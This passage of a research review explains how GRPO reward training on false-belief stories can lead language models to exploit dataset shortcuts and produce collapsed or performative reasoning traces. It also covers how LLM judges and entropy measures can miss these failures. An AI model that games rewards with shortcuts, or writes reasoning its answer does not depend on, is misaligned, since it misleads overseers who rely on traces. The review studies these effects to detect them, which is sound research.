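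On OpenToM, a seven-billion-parameter model given supervised fine-tuning on answers alone scored 99% on first-order questions about whether an object was still in its original place, and 65% on questions about attitude. The location questions may contain a shortcut that the audit missed, or they may be easier to learn without one.

### Whether models use the rules

The audit's formula measures how often a rule is right, not whether it is a bad reason for an answer. The last-jointly-witnessed rule, if coded and run on Hi-ToM stories without claims, would easily qualify as a shortcut. Every templated dataset has at least one program that gets all the answers right, because the script that generates the dataset needs one to produce them. Someone still has to judge whether a successful rule takes account of who witnessed what.

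The existence of a shortcut does not show that a model uses it. Zhong and colleagues print part of a trace from a model trained on data with shortcuts. To answer a question about what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks, the model works out where Jack thinks some beans are and gives that as its answer. It started from Jack, the innermost character, whereas the outermost-character rule would start from Nathan.

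In 2023, He and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4, without any training on Hi-ToM stories. GPT-4 repeated its first-order answer on 72.4% of second-order questions and 59.8% of fourth-order ones, though the correct answers were the same only 30.9% and 22.2% of the time. In three-round stories, it also did better when the right answer was the first or last container mentioned. These patterns often led to wrong answers, so GPT-4 was not relying on the best rule available.

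It would be better evidence if a model made the same mistakes as a particular rule, such as answering "shelf" when asked where Cy thinks Ana thinks the ball is. If the 99% figure is right, the original Hi-ToM dataset has too few questions that could show this, because the outermost-character rule would fail on only two or three of its 240 third- and fourth-order questions.

A clean audit result also does not rule out shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues estimate that language models find 80% of simple shortcuts, and acknowledge that some may remain undiscovered. The search covers only rules that a language model can describe and a programmer can write down. During training, a model can combine many weak clues, none of which would beat the baseline by 20 points alone.

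Zhong and colleagues consider the flagged datasets acceptable for testing and object mainly to their use in training. This makes sense for a model that has never seen similar stories and so has had little chance to learn their patterns, but less so for a model trained on stories from the same script as the test, because a rule it learned in training would work just as well on the test.

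## What a reward for correct answers selects

Whether a model ends up tracking beliefs or using a shortcut depends on which of its responses training makes more likely. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which researchers at DeepSeek proposed in 2024, settles this by repeating four steps:

1. Give the model a story and a question, and sample a group of responses.
2. Score each response with the reward program.
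3. Subtract the group's average score from each score, then divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the response's advantage.
4. Adjust the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model to predict how well a response will score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, so training takes less compute.

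The quantity that GRPO maximises, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, is the expression below without its last term, an optional penalty:

J(θ) = E [ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aᵢ ) ] − β D

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's adjustable numbers |
| E | The average over questions and sampled groups |
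| G | The number of responses in a group |
| Lᵢ | The length of response i in tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| ρᵢₜ | The probability of token t in response i under the updated model, divided by its probability when the response was sampled |
| Rᵢ, Aᵢ | The reward and the advantage of response i |
| ε | A small number, such as 0.2, that limits each update |
| β, D | The size of the penalty, and a measure of how far the model has moved from a reference copy |

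The "min" and "clip" terms limit how much any one update changes the model. With ε at 0.2, once a token in a good response has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. The advantage has no t in its subscript, so every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a careful step, a mistake or the final answer.

### Eight responses to one question

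Lu and colleagues' reward program gives a response 1 point if it is formatted correctly, with its markers in the right places, and −1 if not. It adds 2 points if the format is correct and the answer matches the stored one, and subtracts 2 otherwise. A well-formatted response therefore scores 3 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, while a badly formatted response scores −3 even if its answer is right.

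Suppose a model writes eight well-formatted responses to a question, and five are correct. Each correct response gets a reward of 3 and each wrong one gets −1, so the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.94. The advantage is 1.5 / 1.94 ≈ 0.77 for each correct response and −2.5 / 1.94 ≈ −1.29 for each wrong one.

Suppose two of the five correct responses worked out who saw the object move, and the other three named the last container in the story. All five have an advantage of 0.77, so training reinforces them equally. If one of the wrong responses tracked every character correctly but mixed up two names in its last line, its advantage is −1.29, and training makes its correct steps less likely along with the mistake.

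The exact reward values make little difference here. If a group has only two different scores, the advantages depend only on the share p of responses that are correct. They are √((1−p)/p) for the correct responses and −√(p/(1−p)) for the rest, so rewards of 1 and 0 would also give 0.77 and −1.29. This fits with Zhong and colleagues' finding that changing the scale of their rewards had no noticeable effect on the results.

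### When a shortcut pays better

Over many questions, the strategy that is right more often earns more reward. Under Lu and colleagues' reward, a strategy that always formats its answers correctly and is right a fraction p of the time earns an average of 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 per question. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time therefore averages 2.8, while belief tracking that the model carries out correctly 60% of the time averages 1.4.

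If the model used each strategy half the time, the average reward would be 2.1. A typical belief-tracking response would score 0.7 below that, so training would make belief tracking rarer even though it usually gives the right answer.

Training favours a shortcut only if the shortcut earns more than belief tracking. If the best shortcut in a dataset were right only half the time, it would earn 1.0, and belief tracking would earn more. This is the main reason to look for training data without good shortcuts, as Zhong and colleagues did. A model that could track beliefs correctly 98% of the time would also earn more than the shortcut, but reaching that accuracy takes practice, and the model practises belief tracking less as it uses the shortcut more.

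On questions where the shortcut fails, training favors belief tracking instead. A shortcut that is right on 95% of 3,200 questions is wrong on 160. If seven responses to one of these questions use the shortcut and one tracks beliefs correctly, the correct response has an advantage of 2.65, more than three times as large as in the earlier example. GRPO gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions, which Liu and colleagues regard as a flaw, but here that weight would help belief tracking.

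It helps only if at least one response in the group is correct. Suppose the model samples 16 responses per question, and each has a one-in-16 chance of using belief tracking, which still gives the correct answer 60% of the time. Then 54% of the groups on these 160 questions would contain no correct response. Every advantage in those groups would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from them about belief tracking.

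Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more general theoretical argument in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*. They hold that the usual way of adjusting a model's parameters already favours simple solutions, so rewarding correct answers leads to shortcuts whenever the training data allow them. If so, training could produce a shortcut even when it is no more accurate than proper reasoning. Their argument covers reasoning in general and does not specifically address false-belief stories.

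### Reasoning collapse

Lu and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models on the same 3,200 questions. Three of the models have 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and two have 7 billion. One of the 7-billion-parameter models, the 7B-1M, can take in up to a million tokens of text. A script in the style of Hi-ToM supplied 2,000 of the training questions, on orders zero to three, and ExploreToM supplied the other 1,200. The team kept 600 fourth-order questions for testing.

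At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of eight questions. Two passes through the data took 800 steps and produced about 100,000 responses.

DeepSeek-R1's responses had grown longer as it improved, and Lu and colleagues expected something similar. In the three smaller models, the opposite happened.

| Model | Hi-ToM before | Hi-ToM after | Fourth order before | Fourth order after | Length of responses |
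|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 30.33% | 70.83% | 23.83% | 85.83% | Much shorter |
| 1.5B | 40.67% | 79.17% | 25.17% | 89.33% | 88.4% shorter |
| 3B | 39.17% | 81.17% | 27.50% | 88.17% | Much shorter |
| 7B | 52.17% | 83.33% | 28.83% | 82.83% | About the same |
| 7B-1M | 40.67% | 84.50% | 17.83% | 94.50% | About the same |

They call it reasoning collapse when the traces shrink and lose their content while accuracy rises. In one example from the 0.5B model, the whole trace is "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt, and the correct answer follows. The response earns 3 points, as much as a flawless explanation would, because it has the right markers and the right answer.

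The scores from before training used a different prompt than the later scores, which could account for some of the gains in accuracy. At least some of the shortening came from training, though, because the 3B model's responses kept getting shorter during training while its reward went up.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the capacity to learn proper reasoning. Research on other tasks points to two more possible causes: the way GRPO adjusts for length and a drift towards reasoning that ignores the input. Only the capacity explanation has been even partly tested on false-belief stories, and that test compared models of different sizes without isolating the cause.

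### Limited capacity

A small model may make so many mistakes when it writes out who saw what that it earns more reward by giving a short guess based on a pattern. The results in the table are consistent with this explanation, since the three smallest models collapsed and the two largest did not.

Starting accuracy does not explain why the 1.5B and 7B-1M models behaved differently, since both began at 40.67% on Hi-ToM. The 7B-1M was the worst of the five models on fourth-order questions before training, yet it kept writing long traces and finished with the highest score. It may matter more whether a model's longer traces were right more often than its shorter ones before training. Lu and colleagues do not report this, but they could check it by sampling from the untrained models.

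The small models also kept their general ability to work through a problem. When prompted to think step by step, the 1.5B model solved 70% of a set of school maths problems before reward training and 67% after.

Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that training data matter at least as much as model size. Their 3B model benefited from written reasoning when it trained on OpenToM, which had passed their audit for shortcuts. On ExploreToM, which had failed the audit, the 3B and 7B models reached 93% and 94% accuracy after reward training with reasoning. Zhong and colleagues think the larger model had no advantage there because learning a simple rule takes little capacity.

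They also found that training on ExploreToM left traces short and illogical. They don't say which model wrote those traces, but their default was 7B. If it was that one, larger models can collapse too. Lu and colleagues also trained 7B models partly on ExploreToM, and their traces did not get shorter, so the mix of stories might matter. Nobody has separated the effects of model size and story mix by training several sizes of model on both kinds of data and measuring trace length throughout.

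### The length term in GRPO

GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, Lᵢ, and Liu and colleagues showed that this introduces a bias. In the example with eight responses, each token in a correct 40-token response gets a push of 0.77 / 40 ≈ 0.019, while each token in a correct 400-token response gets a tenth of that. Short correct responses are therefore reinforced more strongly per token. Long wrong responses are penalized less than short ones, at about −0.003 per token against −0.032.

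Liu and colleagues found the bias in maths training, where it made responses longer, the opposite of reasoning collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition problems, and its responses kept growing after its reward began to level off. When they removed the division by length and by the standard deviation, the growth slowed and wrong answers became much shorter.

The same term could produce both results, because its effect depends on how often the model is right. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that GRPO favours shorter responses when it trains only on correct ones and longer responses when it trains only on wrong ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this with an experiment on a simpler training method that has a similar bias, in which models trained on both correct and wrong responses wrote more than models trained on correct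 ones alone. The term would therefore favour longer responses on hard maths problems, where models are often wrong, and shorter ones by the end of Lu and colleagues' training, when most responses were probably correct.

This explanation has two problems. The 7B models were right about as often as the smaller ones after training, and their responses did not shrink. It is also unclear whether Lu and colleagues' training had the length term. They used verl, an open-source library. According to its documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, all of verl's example GRPO scripts average over every token in the batch instead of taking each response separately. Lu and colleagues don't say which setting they chose.

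A later study, *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026), used token-level averaging on false-belief stories. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets. With no constraints on how they reasoned, the models produced traces averaging only 52 tokens. On one Hi-ToM question, the 0.5B model's trace just states the answer, while the 14B model's runs to several sentences. Short traces can evidently occur without the length term. But the study did not repeat the training with the term included or report trace lengths from before training, so it can't show how much difference the term makes.

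Responses may also get shorter simply because a model's long responses are wrong more often, in which case any method that discourages wrong responses will discourage long ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model during GRPO training. The change in length also depends on how the model responds before training. In *GRPO-VPS* (2026), Google's Gemma model began with very short responses and wrote more as training went on, while Qwen models specialised in maths cut out repetition and wrote less. A shorter trace can therefore be better, and length alone is weak evidence of collapse.

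*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which GRPO training on a single maths example rewarded bare answers. Average response length fell from 511 tokens to 46 in 58 steps, mostly in the first 20, and accuracy then dropped on several maths tests. In contrast, the responses of Lu and colleagues' small models became shorter and more accurate at the same time. Written steps seem to matter less for templated stories than for maths, which would also explain why supervised fine-tuning on answers alone does so well on those stories.

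### Reasoning that ignores the input

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied a different kind of failure, in which traces stay fluent but stop depending on the problem. They separate two properties that a single measure of variety would mix together:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

X is the input and Z is the trace. H(Z) is the overall variety of the traces. I(X;Z) is the mutual information between X and Z, the measure from the shortcut audit. Here it measures how much a trace reveals about its input. H(Z|X) is how much the traces vary when the model gets the same input repeatedly. Each of the two terms on the right can be high or low, which gives four possible states.

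| | Varied traces for the same input | Near-identical traces for the same input |
|---|---|---|
| **Traces depend on the input** | Diverse reasoning | Compressed reasoning |
| **Traces barely depend on the input** | Template collapse | Low-entropy collapse |

Researchers often monitor only H(Z|X), the entropy of reasoning traces given the input, so they can miss template collapse, in which traces barely depend on the input. To detect it, Wang and colleagues calculate how likely the model would be to write each trace for every input in a batch, then count how often the true input ranks first. With 64 inputs, the true input would rank first about 1.6% of the time if traces ignored the input. In their training runs, mutual information between inputs and traces fell before the success rate did.

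Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to questions on which all responses score about the same. Those questions give the model little information about which responses are better, but training still applies a penalty for moving away from the reference copy and a bonus for varied output. They argue that the penalty and bonus, which apply in the same way to every input, gradually reduce the differences between traces.

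To test this, they sorted the levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, into quarters by how much rewards varied within each group of responses, then trained a 3B Qwen2.5 model separately on each quarter. The model succeeded 21% of the time after training on the quarter with the most variation and 11% after training on the quarter with the least. Their measure of mutual information fell from 0.95 to 0.73. In GRPO runs, dropping low-variation levels raised success on Sokoban from 12% to 21% but lowered it by three points on another puzzle.

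False-belief training could run into the same problem once a model does well. If each response were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 16 responses would be correct on 44% of questions, and their advantages would be zero. But the responses of Lu and colleagues' 3B model were already getting shorter while its reward was still rising, so there were still differences in reward to learn from. Zhong and colleagues also set the penalty to zero for their text models, and training on ExploreToM still damaged the traces, so the penalty was not the cause, at least in their case.

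Wang and colleagues' main experiments covered puzzles, maths, web searches, online shopping and coding, but no theory-of-mind tasks. The 0.5B model's copied placeholder would count as low-entropy collapse if the model wrote it for every story. Many other collapsed traces would pass the matching test. On one question, the full trace from Lu and colleagues' 1.5B model was "Gracie thinks Ella thinks the tomato is in the blue_bathtub". This trace contains no reasoning, but the names and the tomato make it easy to match to its story. A test for false-belief stories would have to compare versions of a story that have the same names and objects and differ only in who saw the move.

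## What the written reasoning contains and whether the answer follows from it

The length of a trace does not show whether it contains the reasoning needed to answer the question. Researchers have judged traces by reading samples by hand, asking other language models to grade them, and giving them to a second model to see whether its answers improve. These methods mainly test whether a trace fits the story and leads to the answer, which it can do even if the model that wrote it did not rely on it.

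### Four traces about one tomato

Lu and colleagues print the responses of four reward-trained models to the same fourth-order question. Ella, Mila, Benjamin, Gracie and William are in a room with a tomato in a red envelope. Ella leaves first. Mila moves the tomato to a blue bathtub and leaves, and then Benjamin leaves. Gracie moves it to a red bucket and leaves, and William puts it back in the red envelope. Later, Benjamin privately tells Ella that the tomato is in the bathtub. The models must say where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is. The answer is the red envelope, because the tomato was there when Ella left, and neither Gracie nor William knows what Benjamin told her.

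The 7B-1M model goes through the events in order and correctly sets aside Benjamin's remark as "a private interaction". It also writes twice that Mila left before telling Ella, though nothing in the story suggests that Mila meant to tell her anything. The 3B model writes only three sentences. One of them states that "when Benjamin last saw the tomato, it would still be in the red_envelope", which is false, because he last saw it in the bathtub. The model then leaves Benjamin out of the chain of names but still gives the right answer. In the two collapsed traces, the 1.5B model writes only a conclusion, which leaves out two of the four names and is wrong, and the 0.5B model copies a placeholder but gives the right answer.

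This question is a poor test of how the models found their answers. The tomato starts and ends up in the envelope, so a model could answer correctly by naming either its first or its final location. The outermost-character rule from the Hi-ToM audit gives the wrong answer, the bucket, which is where the tomato was when Gracie left.

Even in the best of the four traces, the 7B-1M model works out what Ella believes and then attributes that belief to everyone else in the chain, with little about the hard part, which is what each of them knows. The trace about Nathan, Emma, Jack and the beans, which Zhong and colleagues present as an example of incoherent reasoning, contains a similar inference. The model reasons that Jack stayed in the room after someone moved the beans, then applies his belief to the whole chain. The inference is justified for the tomato, because Ella left first and all the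 others saw her go. For the beans, it is justified only if Nathan and Emma were also there for the move, and the printed lines don't mention where they were.

### Grades from other language models

Lu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade traces on 600 fourth-order questions. It gave each trace up to 10 points for logical coherence and up to 10 for agreement with the facts of the story. The overall grade is the average of the two, rescaled from 0 to 1.

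| Model | Coherence | Facts | Overall grade | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 0.826 | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 7.0 | 0.727 | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.4 | 5.2 | 0.528 | 30.5% |
| 3B before reward training | 4.7 | 3.8 | 0.423 | 27.5% |
| 3B after | 6.2 | 5.7 | 0.598 | 88.2% |
| 7B-1M before reward training | 5.6 | 4.7 | 0.515 | 17.8% |
| 7B-1M after | 6.9 | 7.5 | 0.717 | 94.5% |

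Both trained models improved, including the 3B model, whose traces had become much shorter. Some of this gain may come from more correct answers rather than better reasoning. The prompts gave GPT-4.1, the judge, the correct answer along with each trace, so it may well have given more points to traces that reached that answer. The 7B-1M model reached it on about 18% of the questions before training and on almost all of them afterwards.

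But the grades don't simply follow accuracy. GPT-4o's traces scored slightly higher than the trained 7B-1M model's, although GPT-4o got over half of the questions wrong. The grades may partly reflect how well organised the writing is, which would favour larger models. The coherence prompt also left out the story, so GPT-4.1 could not lower that grade when a step contradicted the events.

Zhong and colleagues had two newer judges, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, grade the traces on logical consistency, fit with the story ("faithfulness" in their paper) and efficiency, each out of 10. They did not tell the judges which model had written each trace, and they averaged the two judges' grades.

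| Training and test stories | Model | Logical consistency | Fit with the story | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | Untrained | 4.2 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| OpenToM | Reward-trained | 8.3 | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| ToMATO | Untrained | 5.4 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| ToMATO | Reward-trained | 8.8 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ExploreToM | Untrained | 4.5 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| ExploreToM | Reward-trained | 1.0 | 9.8 | 8.2 |

The trained model's traces became more logical and contained fewer invented facts on OpenToM and ToMATO, which had passed the audit for shortcuts. On ExploreToM, which had failed it, logical consistency fell almost to the bottom of the scale while accuracy rose above 90%. Zhong and colleagues point out that the near-perfect 9.8 for fit with the story means little, because a trace of a few words is unlikely to contain invented facts. If they had averaged the two grades as Lu and colleagues did, the result would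 have risen from 3.9 to 5.4 and hidden the drop in logical consistency.

The two studies still disagree, because the coherence grade of Lu and colleagues' 3B model went up. The disagreement could come from the judges, the test questions or the training stories, which were mostly in the style of Hi-ToM in one study and all from ExploreToM in the other. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, was also 40 times as high in Zhong and colleagues' study. Having one judge grade both sets of traces would help explain the disagreement.

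A good grade also doesn't show whether the trace affected the answer, and language models are poor at judging that from the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step in solutions to maths problems. They stopped a model after every step, let it finish 50 times from there and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one solution, two remarks about a possible mistake look equally important, but only the second changed the chance of reaching the final answer, raising it from about 52% to 94%.

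In solutions by the small model that the researchers studied most closely, fewer than one step in 40 made a clear difference. They asked other language models to pick out those steps, and on one set of problems the best judge scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Judges that the researchers trained for this task did much better on solutions with wrong answers but remained weak on those with correct answers. If the same is true of false-belief stories, a judge can detect that a trace contradicts itself but can't reliably identify which line the answer depended on.

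### Giving the trace to a second model

In a trace reuse test, researchers give a model the story, the question and another model's trace. If the model does better than it does without the trace, the trace must contain something useful. Lu and colleagues gave traces on fourth-order questions to GPT-4o-mini, then repeated the test without the last sentence of each trace, which often states the answer. Zhong and colleagues removed the final answer from their traces and gave the traces to the 7B model as it was before training.

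| Who wrote the traces | Second model alone | With the full trace | With the ending removed | Accuracy of the model that wrote the traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B-1M, fourth-order questions | 30.5% | 91.83% | 77.33% | 94.5% |
| 3B, fourth-order questions | 30.5% | 76.17% | 55.83% | 88.17% |
| 7B, OpenToM | 46.4% | Not tested | 74.7% | 89.1% |
| 7B, ToMATO | 67.5% | Not tested | 82.0% | 90.0% |

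With their endings removed, the 7B-1M traces closed almost three quarters of the gap between GPT-4o-mini and the model that produced them. The 3B traces closed less than half. On OpenToM and ToMATO, the figure was about two thirds. The larger models' traces therefore contain more than a conclusion, and the 3B model's traces depend more on their conclusions.

But a trace can reveal the answer well before its last sentence. In the 7B-1M model's tomato trace, "red_envelope" appears five times before the conclusion, while the bathtub is mentioned three times and the bucket once. Three of those five mentions are in statements that Ella thinks the tomato is there. GPT-4o-mini could answer correctly by repeating one of those statements or by choosing the container mentioned most often. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that what passes from one model to the other needs more investigation. To check,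 one could remove every statement about what the last-named character thinks, leaving only who moved what and who was present, and give GPT-4o-mini the edited trace.

Oh and colleagues ran a similar test on models they had trained to write a one-sentence rule before each answer. Rules from models with 3 billion or more parameters generally improved GPT-4o-mini's answers, although the 3B model's rules did not help on Hi-ToM. Rules from the 0.5B and 1.5B models made GPT-4o-mini's answers worse, even though those two models answered about 80% of ToMi questions correctly after training. Their rules apparently did not include whatever led them to their answers in a form another model could use.

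Giving one model's reasoning trace to a second model is more informative when the second model does worse with it. If the trace helps, it contains relevant information, but the first model may have settled on its answer before writing the trace. If the trace makes a capable second model do worse, it is unlikely to explain why the first model was right.

### Flawed reasoning and right answers

Zhong and colleagues also had three PhD students sort the trained 7B model's mistakes on OpenToM and ToMATO, and kept a label only if at least two students agreed. In about half of the mistakes, the model had lost track of the character or object in question, for instance by answering a second-order question as if it were first-order. In about 15%, the reasoning was sound but the model chose the wrong option.

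The model answered about one question in ten wrongly, so sound reasoning followed by a wrong choice accounts for roughly 1.5% of all its answers. The students looked only at wrong answers. Bad reasoning followed by a right answer matters more for detecting shortcuts, because it earns full reward, but none of these three studies measured how often it happens.

Lu and colleagues print a ToMi story in which Ava leaves the dining room while a pumpkin is in a basket, and Emily then moves it to a bottle. The 3B model correctly answers that Emily thinks Ava will look in the basket. This answer follows from the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning falsely claims that the story doesn't mention the pumpkin moving.

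Oh and colleagues found that models with up to 1.5 billion parameters often left out of their reasoning the point of view of the character they were asked about, even when they answered correctly. In one story, Noah leaves a patio before someone moves a sweater out of a bucket. Asked where he will look for it, the 0.5B model correctly answers "bucket", but its explanation is "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket." In another case, the same model explains a software engineer's belief about her code by saying that she noticed some donuts.

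Larger models make such mistakes too. In an OpenToM story, Simon moves a pear and Anderson sees him do it. The question is whether Anderson thinks the pear is still in its original place. The 14B model's rule mentions only that Simon moved the pear and leaves Anderson out. The rule still leads to the right answer because Anderson's belief happens to be true, so a model can answer correctly without considering what he saw.

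A mistake in a trace does not always undermine the answer. On a Hi-ToM question about where Jackson thinks Benjamin thinks some corn is, the 14B model writes that Benjamin entered the room after the corn had moved, when in fact he was there the whole time. It then reasons that Jackson will expect Benjamin to think the corn is where Jackson last saw it, which is the correct reason in this story. A count of flawed traces would have to separate errors like this one from errors in the step the answer depends on. Oh and colleagues describe their reading as qualitative and give no percentages.

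### Attention maps

Zhong and colleagues also looked for signs of better reasoning inside the model. When a language model produces a word, an operation called attention gives each earlier word a weight, which sets how much the model draws on the information stored there. They averaged the weights in the model's last layer and plotted which sentences of the story received the most weight as the model wrote its reasoning and answer.

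One attention map covers the OpenToM story in which someone moves a banana out of Matthew's reach. The model trained by reward with written reasoning attended most to two sentences, the one saying that Matthew loves bananas and the one describing the move. The untrained model spread its attention over the story, including irrelevant details about the other character. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning, or by reward without written reasoning, attended mostly to later sentences that were irrelevant to the question.

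Three PhD students marked the sentences needed to answer each of 100 questions. In 89% of cases, all the marked sentences were among the three that received the most attention from the reward-trained model. That is far above chance. If a story had ten sentences and two of them mattered, three sentences picked at random would include both only 7% of the time. But Zhong and colleagues report no such figure for the untrained model or for the other kinds of training, so we can't tell from the 89% whether reward training with reasoning caused this result.

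Attention is also weak evidence that a sentence affects the answer. A model can attend heavily to a sentence that has no effect on its answer. By the last layer, the information that decides the answer may already have moved from the sentence where it appeared to another word, and a map of last-layer attention would miss that move. To show that a sentence matters, researchers would need to change it, or change the model's internal representation of it, and see whether the answer changes.

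### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Researchers can test traces the same way, by cutting a trace short or replacing part of it with something false, then letting the model continue from there. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) explains that if the answer stays the same after the last step is made wrong, the model may be ignoring its trace, or it may be relying on earlier steps or on memorised patterns.

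In these tests, the end of a trace often has little effect on the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared when nine models seemed to settle on an answer internally with when the answer appeared in the text. The two agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In most of the mismatches, the model had already settled but kept writing as if still deliberating, and cutting or corrupting much of that text left the answer unchanged. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also finds that steps written after such a point have little effect on the answer.

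*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into traces and concludes that task difficulty shapes how much the trace affects the answer. In their maths experiments, Du and colleagues found that fewer solutions contained an influential step when the problem sets were easier. Reward training makes templated stories easy for the models, so once a model answers 90% of the questions correctly, its traces may have little effect on its answers. However, Du and colleagues warn that a logically necessary step can still have no measurable effect, because a model stopped just before the step will write it again.

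The closest match to reward training on false-belief stories comes from models that answer questions about images. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on questions about counting and the positions of objects. Other groups had trained all five by reinforcement learning from the same seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

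In one test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an empty remark that the answer would come next. No model lost more than 2.3 percentage points on any of the five main benchmarks, and two gained over five points on one of them. In another test, they began the reasoning with a false statement that pointed to a wrong answer and let the model continue. Accuracy fell substantially but partly recovered when they added "but I think" after the statement. So the models mostly did not need their written reasoning, but it could still mislead them, which removing the reasoning alone would not have shown.

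Some models answered correctly despite the false start. In many of those cases, the trace supported one option and the model chose another. The models least affected by the false statements also had the most mismatches between trace and answer, even when nobody had tampered with the reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues then trained the original model themselves with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and the right format, and tested it at intervals. As training went on, accuracy rose, but the answer generally matched the trace's conclusion less often. They caution that results varied a great deal between runs that differed only in their random starting point. They also note that their measure checks only whether the trace and the answer agree, which they can do even if the trace did not produce the answer.

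It isn't clear that the same drift happens with false-belief stories. In most of the traces published by Lu and colleagues and by Oh and colleagues, the answer agrees with the trace's conclusion, and the weaker step is the earlier one, from the story to that conclusion. None of the three training studies cut or corrupted its models' traces to see whether the answers changed. Oh and colleagues list this among their limitations, since their reward does not check whether the model uses the rule it writes.

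Researchers could easily test this with the tomato story. They could edit the 7B-1M model's trace so that Ella leaves after Mila has moved the tomato, remove everything that follows, and let the model finish. If the model now answered "bathtub", it would be using the trace's account of who saw what. If it still answered "envelope", it would be getting the answer from somewhere else, perhaps the story itself.

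### Tracking beliefs without writing them down

The 0.5B model's placeholder can't have supplied the tomato's location, so the model must have found the answer through internal computation. So must models that learn from answers alone and write no reasoning. That computation could be a shortcut or belief tracking. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a 2026 study of school maths, likewise cautions that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model. Models in that study were trained on traces from unrelated problems and never wrote a valid trace, yet they solved 82% of problems like those in their training data.

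Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how some larger models track beliefs internally. They wrote simple stories in which two characters each fill an opaque container and neither sees what the other does. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. A model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

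The researchers found that the models answer by means of markers that record order. For the question about Carla, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. As the model reads the story, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the drink's marker together with copies of the markers for Carla and the cup. These copies work like an address.
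3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model carries their markers forward to the point where it has to answer. There it looks back for the place with the matching address and retrieves the marker stored with it, "second drink".
4. It then looks back again, this time for the word that has the marker "second drink", and retrieves "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. If the story states that Bob can observe Carla, the model uses another lookback to add information about Carla to what it has for Bob.

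The evidence is stronger than an attention map because the researchers changed the model's internal state and predicted what would happen. They ran Meta's Llama-3-70B on two stories. In the first, the original, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink. In the second, the characters came in the opposite order and the drinks were new, so the right answer was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the internal state at the final word from the second run into the first, one layer at a time.

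Copying the state from a late layer made the model answer "tea", as expected if the state already contained the word itself. Copying it from a middle layer made the model answer "beer", which is not the right answer to either question. The paper's account predicts this, because at the middle layer the state contains only the marker "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

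They tested the visibility lookback similarly, by copying internal states from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't. This changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. If the model's answer didn't depend on who could see what, the copying would not have changed it.

Markers for first and second work differently from the positional shortcuts in the dataset audit. A rule such as "name the last container" applies to every character, whereas a lookback finds the drink that belongs to the character in the question. A lookback that also accounts for who could observe whom meets the definition of belief tracking.

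The stories are very simple, however. They have two characters, nobody leaves a room, no object moves, and the text states who can see whom. All the questions are first-order. Prakash and colleagues studied only stories that the models answered correctly, 80 in each experiment. They also report that the mechanism extends to BigToM, whose stories include changes that a character does not notice. They do not report that it handles nested beliefs like those in Hi-ToM.

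The evidence also comes from models of different sizes. Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks in models with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters, while reasoning collapse appeared in models with 3 billion or fewer. Smaller models may also represent beliefs separately from facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of two seven-billion-parameter models, and that these classifiers could separately identify a character's belief and the true state of the world. According to the same book, Bortoletto and colleagues found that such representations of other people's beliefs become more reliable in larger models, and that even irrelevant changes to the prompt can disturb them.

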